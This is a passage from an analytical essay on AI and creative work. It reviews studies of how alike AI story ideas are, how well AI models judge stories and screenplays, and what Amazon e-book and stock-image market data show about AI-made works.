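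People rated the resulting stories more creative than the ordinary model's in 70.3% of comparisons. On the measure that compares story diagrams, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 0.37 to 0.55. A Qwen model four times as large improved only from 0.47 to 0.48, and its score for writing quality fell from 7.4 to 6.3 out of 10. The Qwen model had to train on texts from an older related model because its developers never released the raw version, so its size may not explain these weaker results.

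*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) trains models on whole sets of stories instead. The method rewards a set for covering genres, styles and tones evenly and for not repeating names, but only when the stories meet a minimum standard. On two small models, it increased diversity by more than 9% on average compared with other approaches. A set could still earn much of that reward by retelling the lighthouse story as a romance, a horror story and a comedy.

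### When sameness matters

Someone who wants one good film idea loses little if a stranger has the same idea. Some of the ideas that AI leaves out are also weak. In Terwiesch and colleagues' data, the further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had proposed, the less willing consumers were to buy it. People and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that were above the median for both novelty and purchase intent. Someone looking for a sound commercial premise might therefore not miss the ideas that AI leaves out, though a film-maker looking for something peculiar would.

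The position changes when ideas compete. If any two users of a chatbot had a 1% chance of getting the same premise, a writer who pitched alongside 49 other users would have a 39% chance of matching at least one of them. Azad and Baten use similar reasoning to estimate what a shared model costs its users. If X other people use it, the cost is

γ(1 − e^(−XΔ)),

where γ is the value of being distinctive and Δ is how much more alike the model's ideas are than people's. With ten other users, the models they tested would destroy between 73% and 96% of that value. The shape of the formula is more believable than these percentages, because it treats a rise in average similarity as if it were the chance of a damaging overlap. Two stories can be somewhat more alike without any buyer minding.

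Studios also have reason to care how alike ideas are, because they make several films at once. Suppose a studio releases ten equally risky films. If their results are independent, the average result varies only 32% as much as a single film's. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, the average varies 74% as much, and the studio has lost most of the protection it gained by making ten films. For example, ten films about lonely men with secrets could all fail in the same year for the same reason. The loss to a culture is harder to measure, because it consists of films that were never made.

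Genre films written by people, such as slashers, are also alike, and audiences often want them to be. The proper test is whether AI's ideas are more alike than those people produce under the same constraints. Azad and Baten compared models' and people's answers to the same prompts, one of which asked for a story of at most 100 words about a parachute that will not open. Everyone given that prompt has to write about falling, but the AI stories still had only 37% to 49% as much variety as the human ones, or 51% to 59% when the comparison used plot summaries instead of the full text.

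The objection still has some force for film, because these human authors were amateurs writing for fun. Professionals imitating last year's hit may produce work that is much more alike, which would make AI's extra sameness smaller. But a studio developing a slasher film can find out which others are in production and change its setting to avoid overlap, whereas two writers who each got the same setting from a chatbot will not find out until they pitch it.

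## Tests of AI as a judge of creative work

Somebody has to read those pitches, and their number grows as ideas and drafts become easier to produce. A machine that judged well could choose among far more of them than a person has time to read. But a machine's score as a judge means little without a human score for comparison.

### How well people judge

Film executives' collective judgment seems to have some predictive value, although the industry's favourite saying about its own foresight is the screenwriter William Goldman's "nobody knows anything". Luo, Macher and Wahlen studied the Black List, the executives' annual ranking of unproduced scripts. In *Judgment Aggregation in Creative Production* (2021), they found that listed scripts were more likely than similar unlisted ones to become films, and that those films earned more.

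The Black List's method is crude. Many executives take part because nominating a script takes little effort, but they share no criteria, and nobody records which scripts each of them has read. A script with five nominations might have had six readers or two hundred. The list may also cause some of the success it seems to predict. In *Does the Black List find talent or launch it?*, Follows separates the claim that the list spots good scripts from the claim that it makes careers. Extra attention from buyers could explain why more of the listed scripts get made. It explains less well why audiences then buy more tickets, unless the list also attracts better directors and actors.

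Disagreement among human judges also limits how well any machine can score. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts had an agreement score of 0.41, where 0 is chance, and their lay readers only 0.08. If chance means agreeing on half of the pairs, a machine that always chose the majority's favourite would match a single judge at most

(1 + √k) / 2

of the time, where k is the agreement score. That comes to 82% for the experts and 64% for the lay readers, so a machine that matched individual lay readers 64% of the time might be making no mistakes at all. The limit is higher when a test uses the pooled verdict of many readers, because their individual quirks partly cancel out.

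### Learning from pairs of stories

The easiest way to get a machine judge is to show a chatbot two stories and ask which is better. A reward model is more specialised, because it learns from a large set of human choices. It reads one story at a time and gives it a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the numbers for two stories into the probability that readers will prefer the first:

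P = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

Suppose the first story scores 1.5 and the second 0.5. The model then gives the first story a 73% chance of being the one readers choose. The training penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the story readers actually chose. The penalty is −ln(0.73), or 0.31, if they chose the first story, and −ln(0.27), or 1.31, if they chose the second. Training then adjusts the model to raise the chosen story's score and lower the other's, and the adjustment is almost three times as large after the wrong prediction as after the right one.

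A single score per story describes a divided audience poorly. If half the readers love the first story and hate the second, and the other half feel the reverse, the formula gives both stories the same score, just as it would if every reader were indifferent and chose by coin toss.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on stories from a Reddit forum where people write stories from premises others post, and readers vote for the ones they like. The training set had 43,827 pairs of stories from before 2023, and the test set had 2,480 pairs of later stories.

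Votes are an imperfect measure of preference, partly because a story posted early has more time to collect them. Fein and colleagues therefore used only pairs in which the winner was posted later than the loser and had a clear lead in votes. Longer stories had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. These precautions mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule scored no higher than 65% on the test. Another, trained on more than a million pairs without the length correction, reached only 70% and usually preferred the longer story.

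The best general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the readers' votes on 73% of the test pairs. The best reward model, based on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, agreed on 78%. Smaller general models with public weights agreed on 56% to 60%. The reward model had learned from votes on older stories and still predicted votes on newer ones, so at least some of what these readers like is stable from year to year.

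Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to see why readers preferred one story to the other. Winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or wordplay. In one, a tyrant queen defeats her opponents with absurd politeness. Losing stories were often dry or confusing. One was a science-fiction story with a soldier, a chip, a woman called Gabby and a shape-shifting monster. Stories rarely lost because of bad grammar.

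To test whether the reward model could also judge AI fiction, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. They then showed 46 people the stories that the model had ranked best and worst, and people tended to prefer the one it ranked best. The result is useful, but telling the best story from the worst is easier than choosing between the best and the second best, as an editor often must.

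These percentages can be converted into the accuracy, a, used earlier to calculate the value of selection. If scores and quality both follow bell curves, a judge with accuracy a picks the better of two random stories with probability

1/2 + arcsin(a)/π.

Claude's 73% corresponds to an accuracy of 0.66, and the reward model's 78% to 0.77. The second is close to the 0.8 of the imaginary writer with good taste. Both figures are inflated because the test left out pairs with similar vote counts, which are the hardest to judge. The test also defines quality by Reddit votes.

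### Choosing between two competent texts

General models did much worse in a test that tried to remove easy clues. For *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 20 AI models write in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals. They discarded texts with serious errors. Eleven trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The resulting test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in which annotators clearly preferred one.

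Fourteen general models used as judges chose the preferred text only 53.9% of the time on average. That corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.12, within the range of 0.08 to 0.18 that Girotra and colleagues found for students ranking their own product ideas. Given the 100 independent AI ideas in the earlier example, a judge this weak would on average choose an idea worth 0.51, compared with 1.70 for the writer with good taste.

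| Judge | Test | Agreed with people | Equivalent accuracy (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LitBench | 73% | 0.66 |
| Llama reward model | LitBench | 78% | 0.77 |
| Average of 14 general models | WritingPreferenceBench, both languages | 53.9% | 0.12 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro, best general model | WritingPreferenceBench, English | 68.7% | 0.55 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, best reward model | WritingPreferenceBench, English | 81.8% | 0.84 |

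The average, which Ying and colleagues call statistically indistinguishable from chance, hides large differences between models. Random guessing on 1,200 pairs would nearly always score between 47% and 53%, but Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7%. OpenAI's o3, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 48.1%. A company that chose its judge for its reasoning ability might therefore have done worse than one that chose its judge at random.

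The best reward model matched the annotators on 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese ones. Ying and colleagues credit its success to the reasoning it writes out before choosing, but something else about the model, perhaps the examples it learned from, probably matters more. Two other reward models that reason first scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and general models that reason did no better than those that don't. When Fein and colleagues trained a reward model to explain itself before choosing, its accuracy fell to 72%.

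For film, the most worrying result is the models' poor performance on scripts. In English, o3 chose the preferred poem 72.0% of the time but the preferred script only 21.7% of the time. Random guessing would score about 50%, so o3 was mostly picking the script that the annotators had marked down. Thirteen of the 14 general models scored below 50% on English scripts, and their average was about 32%.

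One explanation is that these models favor elaborate writing, whereas a script reader values economy, as Schrader did in the description of the BMW. Ying and colleagues did not test this, and their Chinese results are a reason to doubt it, since 13 of the 14 models scored above 50% on Chinese scripts. The samples are also tiny. The percentages for o3 fit 5 correct answers out of 23 English scripts and 18 out of 25 poems. With so few scripts, o3's true rate on English scripts could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 42%. That whole range is below chance, but all the models judged the same few pairs, so one odd preference among four English annotators could have lowered most of the models' scores at once.

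### What machine judges respond to

People and machines can also disagree about a whole class of writing. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, 115 people rated short stories without knowing who had written them. Reddit users wrote half the stories, and five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other half. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human stories averaged 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI stories scored reliably higher on only two of 11 qualities, authenticity and richness of detail.

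An LLM judge, Meta's Llama 3.3, rated the AI stories higher than the human stories on all 11 measures. It gave all the AI stories full marks for creativity, originality, effectiveness, detail, fluency and value. The human stories averaged 4.90 for creativity, so the gap was small, but only because the scores were so close to the maximum. For novelty, where its scores were lower, it gave the human stories 4.20 and the AI stories 4.90.

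An AI judge that gives 100 stories the same mark can't choose between them. Among the stories written by people, the AI's marks for surprise had almost no rank correlation with human raters' marks (0.01). It agreed with people most on richness of detail (0.31). Each story had only about two human raters, so their ratings were noisy, which would have lowered even a perfect judge's correlations.

The equal human ratings should also be treated with caution. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and the stories were available in both Italian and English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so some raters may have been comparing AI stories with human plots in an AI's prose, which would tend to make the two sets look more alike. The judge was a single model from 2024, much older than most of the models whose stories it rated highly.

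Post-training may cause this favouritism by teaching a model to reward predictable writing as well as produce it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. Every version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

Training made the models' stories more predictable, as expected. Measured by an outside model, stories from the trained OLMo-2 versions were 7% to 9% less surprising, word by word, than those from the untrained version, and stories from the trained Zephyr versions were 24% to 25% less surprising. Training hardly changed which stories the models judged to be better. By the best estimate, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts,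 however, the experiment could have missed an increase of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most.

So post-training may not be why judges favour AI prose, at least in small models. The two results don't conflict, because Nik Khah and Bahreini's judges never evaluated a human story. A judge could favour AI stories for their rich detail or smoothness even if predictability doesn't affect its judgement.

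Before relying on any judge, the researchers checked whether it preferred a story to the same words in random order, and accidentally found a different problem. Every version passed when asked which text was "better". When asked which was "more creative", both untrained versions passed but every trained version failed. Most of the trained versions tended to choose whichever text came first. One Zephyr version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time.

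That judge seems to have equated creativity with unusualness, and random words are unusual. Nik Khah and Bahreini also found that trained judges asked about creativity became more influenced by a story's length and by the order of the two texts. People who use a chatbot to compare premises can reduce some of these problems by asking which is better, then swapping the order and asking again. Larger models might not fail so badly, but checking them with scrambled words takes only a minute.

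A subtler version of that check resembles Hume's story of the key in the wine barrel. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) damaged passages by famous authors, including Virginia Woolf and George Orwell, in several ways and asked DeepSeek R1 to score each version out of 10. On average, simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.8 for simplifying the sentence structure and 2.3 for making the voice generic. Making the voice generic lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points but Orwell's by only 0.4. One might expect this from a judge with some delicacy, since Orwell's plain style leaves less to remove.

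But the model could identify some of the books. In a related test of 30 texts, its working notes named the author or the work for six, including four of the five literary texts. Those four averaged 9.5, and the fifth, a passage by James Baldwin, scored 8. A model that has memorized *Mrs Dalloway* may detect changes to the text without being able to tell good prose from bad. The samples are very small, but the problem affects any test that uses famous work, including the best-known test on screenplays.

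### Judging screenplays

Film companies have long paid people to read scripts and write coverage, a report that summarises and comments on a script and recommends either passing on it or considering it. Several small firms now sell AI tools that write coverage. The talent agency WME uses one of them, ScriptSense, to sort through submissions, according to RightsTech's *Hollywood Script Readers Fear AI* (2025).

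Professional script readers have tested whether AI tools can do their job. A study conducted under the Editors Guild, the union for full-time story analysts, compared human script coverage with coverage from several AI tools. Variety reporter Gene Maddaus describes the study in the magazine's podcast *AI Vs. Script Readers* (2025). The AI tools wrote loglines as well as people did, and perhaps better. Their longer summaries were passable but not as good as a professional's. On notes, where readers judge whether a script works and has anything new to say, "the humans still beat the AI hands down".

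This order makes sense because a logline describes a plot that is already on the page, whereas a note requires an opinion about what the script should have been. But the testers were defending their own jobs, as Maddaus acknowledges. He gives no scores and doesn't say whether the people comparing the reports knew which ones came from AI. The result is also more than a year old. It is fairly good evidence that 2025 coverage tools summarised well, but weaker evidence of how far behind their notes were.

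Other reports from script readers suggest that AI tools praise too much. In *AI Script Coverage*, Daniel Calvisi, who used to write coverage for studios, describes giving Google's Gemini four scripts to assess and finding it "way too nice". It praised even a beginner's script. It also praised the first episode of *Breaking Bad* for its flawless three-act structure, although the episode has a teaser and four acts. A writer may enjoy notes like these, but they don't help a producer choose between scripts if every script is recommended. Llama's full marks for 100 AI stories were unhelpful for the same reason.

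Quilty, an AI tool launched in 2026, ranks scripts. It combines its assessments of story, commercial prospects, cultural resonance and ease of production into one score out of 100. TheWrap gave it the scripts of four films that had already come out.

| Film | Quilty score | Box office |
|---|---|---|
| *Christy* | 71 | $2.3 million |
| *Barbie* | 70 | $1.44 billion |
| *Sinners* | 69 | $369 million |
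| *Die Hard* | 63 | Over $140 million (1988) |

Quilty ranked the scripts of four films and put *Christy*, a boxing drama starring Sydney Sweeney, above three hits. *Christy* had one of the worst openings ever for a film in wide release. The ranking is very weak evidence for TheWrap's conclusion that Quilty lacks human intuition, though the conclusion may be right. The top three scores are within two points of one another, and Quilty put the three hits in the right order. It ordered three of the six possible pairs of films correctly, which is the average for a random ranking. A random ranking would put the flop on top one time in four. It would also be perfect one time in 24, so a perfect ranking by Quilty would not have proved much either.

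The choice of films further weakens the comparison. TheWrap picked *Christy* because the film had failed, and says it had no strict method for choosing the others. Quilty also assumed that each film would come out in 2027 or 2028, which puts an older film like *Die Hard* at a disadvantage. Quilty's makers say it removes identifying information from scripts, but a model that has read about *Barbie* would probably recognise the script without its title page. Box office is also a poor measure of a script. *Christy* may have had a good script and failed because of its subject, its marketing or the weekend it opened. Every script in the trial had also been good enough for somebody to finance, so the trial didn't test a reader's main job, which is to reject the hundreds that aren't.

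Quilty's comments are more revealing than its ranking. It criticized the "clunky dialogue" in *Sinners*, which had won an Oscar for its screenplay, and called the script a Tarantino imitation without the rhythm. The Tarantino comparison appeared in a section called "Brutally Honest Review", so the format may have prompted the harshness, but an executive who trusted it would have asked Ryan Coogler to remove what made the dialogue distinctive. Quilty's practical advice was better. It recommended a budget of $145 million for *Barbie*, which cost between $130 million and $145 million, but only $65 million for *Sinners*, which cost $100 million.

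### What the saved hours buy

Producers have a reason to use these tools even if the notes are poor. Erik Barmack, a producer who used to run international originals at Netflix, estimates in *AI Script Coverage* that AI saves his company about three hours per script. At ten scripts a week, that is about 1,500 hours a year, or roughly three-quarters of a full-time job. Lidsky repeats the estimate in *Hollywood Is Deploying AI For Script Evaluations* and warns that AI coverage can describe things that aren't in the script. The figure is one producer's rough estimate and doesn't include time spent checking for such errors.

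Saving time can improve the choice of script as well as reduce its cost. A person with an accuracy of 0.6 would pick the better of two scripts about 70% of the time. If that person can read only ten scripts, the selection formula implies that a machine that reads 100 can choose as well with an accuracy of only 0.37, which means picking the better of two about 62% of the time. Only two of the 14 general models in WritingPreferenceBench, Doubao-1.5-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, exceeded 62% on English writing overall, and none did on English scripts.

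The calculation also assumes that the machine's mistakes are random. If it marks down every strange script, a company could read ten times as many scripts and still never see the one it most wanted. In *What's The Story?*, published in the Editors Guild's magazine CineMontage, a story analyst complained that AI "can't recognize material as being novel or innovative". Nobody has properly tested that claim for scripts. Llama's failure to predict which stories would surprise people is consistent with the claim, but that test covered only one old model.

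A company would not normally discover this problem, because nobody reads the scripts that the machine rejects. Having a person read a random sample of them would help. At Barmack's rates, reading one in 20 would take 75 of the 1,500 hours saved.

### Whether agreement with readers is taste

A judge that predicts Reddit votes has learned what a particular audience likes on a first reading. A studio would pay for that ability, but Hume would not have called it taste, because he distrusted first readings. A twist ending gives the kind of pleasure most likely to fade on a second reading. Ying and colleagues' annotators were closer to Hume's critics because they had training and a written standard. But they scored each text against that standard, and the study did not test whether they still admired the text a month later.

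The two kinds of judgement can conflict, as they did between Marco and colleagues' two groups of readers. A machine that agreed perfectly with one group would disagree with the other wherever they differed, so its score would depend on which group supplied the answers. Researchers testing whether AI has taste therefore need to say whose taste they mean.

Fein and colleagues suggest that aligning models with human creativity may amount to "curating a great reading list". This has some merit, since people also acquire taste partly by reading what others admire. But someone with taste can also be right to prefer an unpopular work. None of these tests could credit a machine for such a judgment, because they count every disagreement with the readers as an error.

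One remedy is to train a reward model only on Schrader's choices, so that it would not need to match Reddit users' preferences. Training would require many more choices than the three good ideas he picked from ten, but he has made plenty in fifty years of deciding which pages to keep. The model would copy his taste, including his mistakes, and might save him time.

All these scores may also be out of date. The general judges in LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench date from 2025 or earlier, and TheWrap does not say which model Quilty uses. Comparable tests of judges built on the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find. A current model could write far better notes than the ones the Editors Guild's readers beat, and it could also give ratings just as flattering as Llama's.

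Repeating the old tests would help only partly, because a new model may have seen the stories and their votes during training. Unproduced screenplays are a better source, since few people have written about them. Reliably distinguishing a judge that is right 60% of the time from one guessing at random would take about 200 pairs. If three people each read the 400 scripts in those pairs, at three hours per script, they would need 3,600 hours in total, which may explain why WritingPreferenceBench has so few scripts. But studios and agencies have paid readers to evaluate scripts for decades, and they could test a new model on rejected scripts from their files, with the original readers' verdicts hidden.

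## Sales and usage data from creative markets

Almost anyone can publish an e-book on Amazon without an editor's approval, so readers do the selecting. Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated text to the company but does not tell customers. Its sales figures therefore show how people treat unlabelled AI writing when they are spending their own money.

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) counted new English-language e-books by searching Amazon's 30 categories month by month. About 100,000 appeared each month in 2020 and 2021, and more than 300,000 in late 2025. Fiction grew less than some kinds of non-fiction. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, releases rose 9.1-fold in travel and 5.3-fold in self-help, but 3.1-fold in romance, 2.5-fold in science fiction and fantasy, and only 1.3-fold in literature and fiction.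 A good part of the increase is therefore not evidence about whether AI can invent a story.

### Finding the AI books

Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, an AI detector. They counted a book as AI unless Pangram classified the whole preview as human. Almost no books from before 2023 were counted as AI. AI books made up 23% of releases in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. A check based on yearly release totals, which assumes that every release above the 2022 level came from AI, gives similar shares of 27%, 30% and 58%.

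The check would miss established authors who quietly switched to AI without publishing more. Pangram also rarely detected text from the fine-tuned models in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, so the best AI prose on Amazon may be passing as human. A novel counts as human-written here even if its author took the premise from ChatGPT, as long as the author wrote every sentence. The data can therefore show how books with recognisable AI prose sell, but not how books based on AI's ideas sell.

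Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel mainly used the number of customer ratings. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, the researchers recorded each book's ratings in February and April 2026, worked out how fast ratings grow at each age, and projected every book's total to six years after release. Among books from the same category and month, AI books typically received 61% fewer ratings. They also averaged 0.2 fewer stars and had worse sales ranks, although they cost about half as much. Ratings are a fair but imprecise guide to sales, since the correlation between the two was about 0.6 seven months after release (both on a logarithmic scale).

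Faster growth in a category's releases brought no detectable improvement in its 200 most-used new books of the month. Lower-ranked books, in the middle of the market, did improve. The 700th most popular book in a fast-growing category had more readers than the book previously at that rank. If AI had simply added more draws from the same distribution, the top books should have improved too, as they do in the selection formula when n rises.

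### What the extra books were worth to readers

Economists measure the benefit to buyers as consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated it with a model in which each reader chooses among the year's new books or chooses none. The model infers a book's appeal, δ, from how many people used it. Surplus is then proportional to

ln[1 + (Σ e^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)],

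where the sum runs over all the books on offer. The number σ, between 0 and 1, describes how closely books substitute for one another. When it is near 1, a new book mostly takes readers from other books and adds little. The researchers set σ at 0.443, a value from their earlier work, and calculated the surplus with the AI books and without them.

Because appeal comes from usage, the answer depends almost entirely on a, the AI books' share of all usage. The gain from having them is very nearly

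(1 − a)^(−(1−σ)) − 1.

Reimers and Waldfogel put the gain at 0.4% for 2023, 3.3% for 2024 and 7.2% for 2025. Working backwards from these figures gives AI books about 1%, 6% and 12% of usage in those years, as measured by ratings. AI books made up more than half of the new books in 2025.

With other plausible values of σ, the 2025 gain ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%. The model also leaves out the time readers lose to bad books and assumes that human authors would have published the same books without AI. It compares only books released in the same year, but readers can also buy older ones, so the gain across all available books is presumably smaller.

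The estimate has changed a lot between versions. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel wrote that AI could eventually raise surplus "by a quarter to a half", but that version had no AI detection and projected a long-run steady state. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a May summary from the research bureau that issues the paper, gives a gain of about 5%, or 10% at the peak rate of releases. It also reports that surplus would have fallen by 13% if books had got worse without becoming more numerous. The 7.2% comes from the May revision, in which Reimers and Waldfogel were able to remove the AI books and estimate what readers would lose.

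Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) have retitled their paper *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*. "Usage" is the better word, since a good book can go unread. In the latest abstract, they drop the percentage and say only that surplus rose "modestly". Readers gained something in every version, but the estimate fell from as much as 50% to 7% within months, which makes it too unstable to rely on.

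### Who publishes the AI books

AI books may sell poorly because AI makes books worse, or because the people who use it would have sold few books anyway. To separate these explanations, Reimers and Waldfogel followed more than 6,000 authors in eight small categories, including romantasy (romantic fantasy) and mysteries with female detectives. Authors who had published nothing before 2023 used AI in more than 40% of their books, compared with about 10% for returning authors. Returning authors who had been more successful used it less.

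The researchers then compared AI books with other books by the same author. Converted into percentages, their estimates are:

| Year of release | AI books' shortfall in ratings, all authors | Shortfall against the same author's other books |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89% | 35% |
| 2024 | 84% | 30% |
| 2025 | 78% | 29% |

Between 60% and 65% of the shortfall therefore comes from differences in who uses AI. Anyone who judged the tool by the average AI book would blame it for the weakness of its users.

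Even the 29% shortfall may not be entirely due to AI, because an author who writes some books with AI and others without it may use AI for the ones they care about least. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the fall in the within-author shortfall from 35% to 29% to better technology, but that change is well within the margin of error. The narrowing in the first column is more reliable, and it partly reflects better authors taking up AI.

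For a person with few ideas, neither column makes quite the right comparison, because many of the newcomers might never have finished a book without AI and so would have had no readers. AI ideas helped the weaker writers in Doshi and Hauser's study improve their stories, and something similar may have happened on Amazon. But a better story can still go almost unread among 300,000 new books a month.

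### Whether human authors lose

A study by researchers from Columbia, Stony Brook and elsewhere looked at fiction alone and had better data on sales. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), they took 14,419 self-published genre novels that came out between January 2023 and March 2026 and ran the full text through Pangram. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales figures. (Large publishers have an interest in the result, because harm to the market for books matters in copyright cases against AI companies.)

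Books in which Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the text made up 20% of titles, 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue within 90 days of release. Those with more than half the text flagged made up 15% of titles, 7.9% of sales and 7.1% of revenue.

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* |
|---|---|---|
| Books | E-books of all kinds | Self-published genre fiction |
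| Text checked | First 1,000 words or so | Whole book |
| What counts as AI | Any detected AI text | More than 25% of the text |
| AI share of titles | 53% (2025) | 20% (2023 to early 2026) |
| AI share of demand | About 12% of usage, implied (2025) | 12.1% of sales |
| Human authors | Usage per book stable | Revenue per book down |

By these figures, the average AI book of 2025 had about 12% as much usage as the average human book in the first study, while the average AI novel sold about 55% as many copies as the average other novel in the second. Much of the difference probably comes from sampling, because the second study left out titles that rarely sold, and AI books are common among those.

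The second study also found that some AI books sold well. The best-selling one earned $643,000 in its first year, from about 80,000 sales, and eight titles under one author's name brought in $1.7 million before Amazon took its share. Sales reflect the concept, prose, cover, price, advertising and author's following together, so these sums don't show that an AI had a good idea. Monthly instalments under one name may also attract readers simply because they dislike waiting.

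The researchers' main claim is that AI books dilute the market, so that each book earns less. Between early 2023 and mid-2026, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold but revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by 54%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the data include only books released since January 2023, so every book was new in the first quarter and most were old by 2026. Suppose that 100 books come out every quarter, and each earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one. By the 14th quarter, average revenue per book would be about $26, a fall of 74% without any dilution.

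A second measure avoids the problem by comparing each book's revenue over the same length of time after launch. Later books still earned less than earlier ones, even when they contained no AI text. Revenue per book fell most in the genres with the most AI text and rose in fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared last and was least common. This is decent evidence of dilution, though genres differ in many other ways.

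Human-written books held about 88% of the top 25 places in genres and months with the least AI, and about 63% in those with the most. Some of that drop would happen automatically, since a genre with fewer human-written books has fewer that can reach the top 25.

Reimers and Waldfogel found no such harm. Authors who were active before ChatGPT have published more since 2024, and readers used human-written books about as much as before. The latest version of their paper adds that these authors published non-AI books at a stable rate, so the increase seems to come from AI. Both studies could be right, because an author can keep writing and getting ratings while earning less per book, especially in a crowded genre such as romance.

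The second study also measured how much of the best-sellers' text consists of rare phrases found in existing books. It counted phrases of five or more words that appear in at most five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a huge sample of the web, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture". These phrases covered 41.6% of the text of the 200 top-earning AI books, 37.2% of the top human self-published books and 19.1% of 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. The gap between AI and human best-sellers is real but small. The gap between human best-sellers and prize novels is about four times as large, so on this measure writing for the genre market reduces originality far more than using AI does.

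### Markets for pictures

Studies of images give firmer evidence that AI crowds people out, because some markets allowed AI images while similar ones banned them. In December 2022, one of the largest sellers of stock images began accepting AI images for some subjects but still banned them for others because of legal worries about brand names in images. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared how the two groups of subjects changed, so that anything affecting the whole site would cancel out.

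In subjects where the site allowed AI, the number of active sellers rose by 88%, while the number who did not use AI fell by 23%. Sellers produced 78% more images a month, although the supply of non-AI images shrank. Total sales rose by only 39%, so each image was less likely to sell. AI images were labeled and every image cost the same, so buyers did not choose AI images because they mistook them for human work or because they were cheaper. Some artists may have moved to subjects where AI was not allowed, which would make the comparison exaggerate how much AI displaced them.

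Goldberg and Lam found that variety rose by 28% to 35%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that AI ideas are alike, because the figure covers the whole market, where many new sellers were typing many different requests, often for niche subjects. In some of those niches, nearly all production shifted to AI. Human sellers kept a larger share of the market for pictures of people, where a seller needs a signed release from the person shown.

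*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines how the launch of NovelAI's image generator in October 2022 affected artists who kept working by hand on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art. The generator suited single illustrations but could not keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one comic panel to the next. A month after the launch, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations and 4% of new comics. The study therefore uses about 60,000 comic artists as a comparison group for 675,000 illustrators.

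Relative to the comic artists, illustrators posted 10.1% less after the launch. Those who linked to shops or paid subscriptions posted 14.3% less, and the most prolific 1% posted about 15% less. The least active half posted about 7% more, perhaps because some of them used AI for sketches. Each illustration also received roughly 30% fewer bookmarks, which users add to save pictures they like.

Fewer than one in 200 established artists switched to posting mainly AI work. Newcomers posted nearly 90% of the AI illustrations, at about 15 a month each, ten times the rate of established illustrators. In the first months after posting, an AI illustration received 63 bookmarks a month and a human-made one received 75. By posting so many more pictures, the newcomers could take attention away from other illustrators without making better ones.

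Illustrators could also have cut back in protest or out of discouragement. Kim and colleagues tested whether competition was responsible by comparing franchises such as *Pokémon* and *Genshin Impact*. Bookmarks fell clearly further in franchises that AI artists had entered more heavily. Uploads also fell further there, but that difference could have been chance (p = 0.075). The illustrators most exposed to AI started drawing for more franchises and avoiding the tags most common on AI pictures. A screenwriter might similarly avoid premises that a chatbot is likely to suggest.

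### Good excerpts and ordinary books

In blind tests, ordinary readers chose AI prose over human prose somewhat more than half the time, but most AI books on Amazon go unread. The tests used short scenes that a famous author had already planned, whereas someone selling a novel has to come up with a premise and sustain it for a whole book. The researchers also prompted and fine-tuned their models carefully, while anyone could publish a hastily made book on Amazon.

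A capable tool may even encourage people to stop early. In an experiment reported in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025), professional illustrators with AI assistance improved their work quickly at first, but further effort then brought much less improvement than it did without AI. Many chose to save time and accept a worse final picture. If professionals do this, someone publishing a novel a month probably does too.

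AI could also win most comparisons with human novels and still produce fewer hits, because steady writers produce fewer exceptional books than erratic ones. If AI novels were a quarter of a standard deviation better than human ones on average but only 70% as varied, they would win 58% of random pairings. But a human novel would be nearly seven times as likely to reach the standard of the top 1% of human novels, and the books near the top sell far more copies than the rest.

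These numbers are invented, and newer models could change both the average and the spread. The Pixiv study ends in March 2023. The newest novel in the book data came out in March 2026 and was written with a model available some time before that. Novels written with models from late 2026 have barely begun to sell.

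## How film and television writers use AI and what the rules allow

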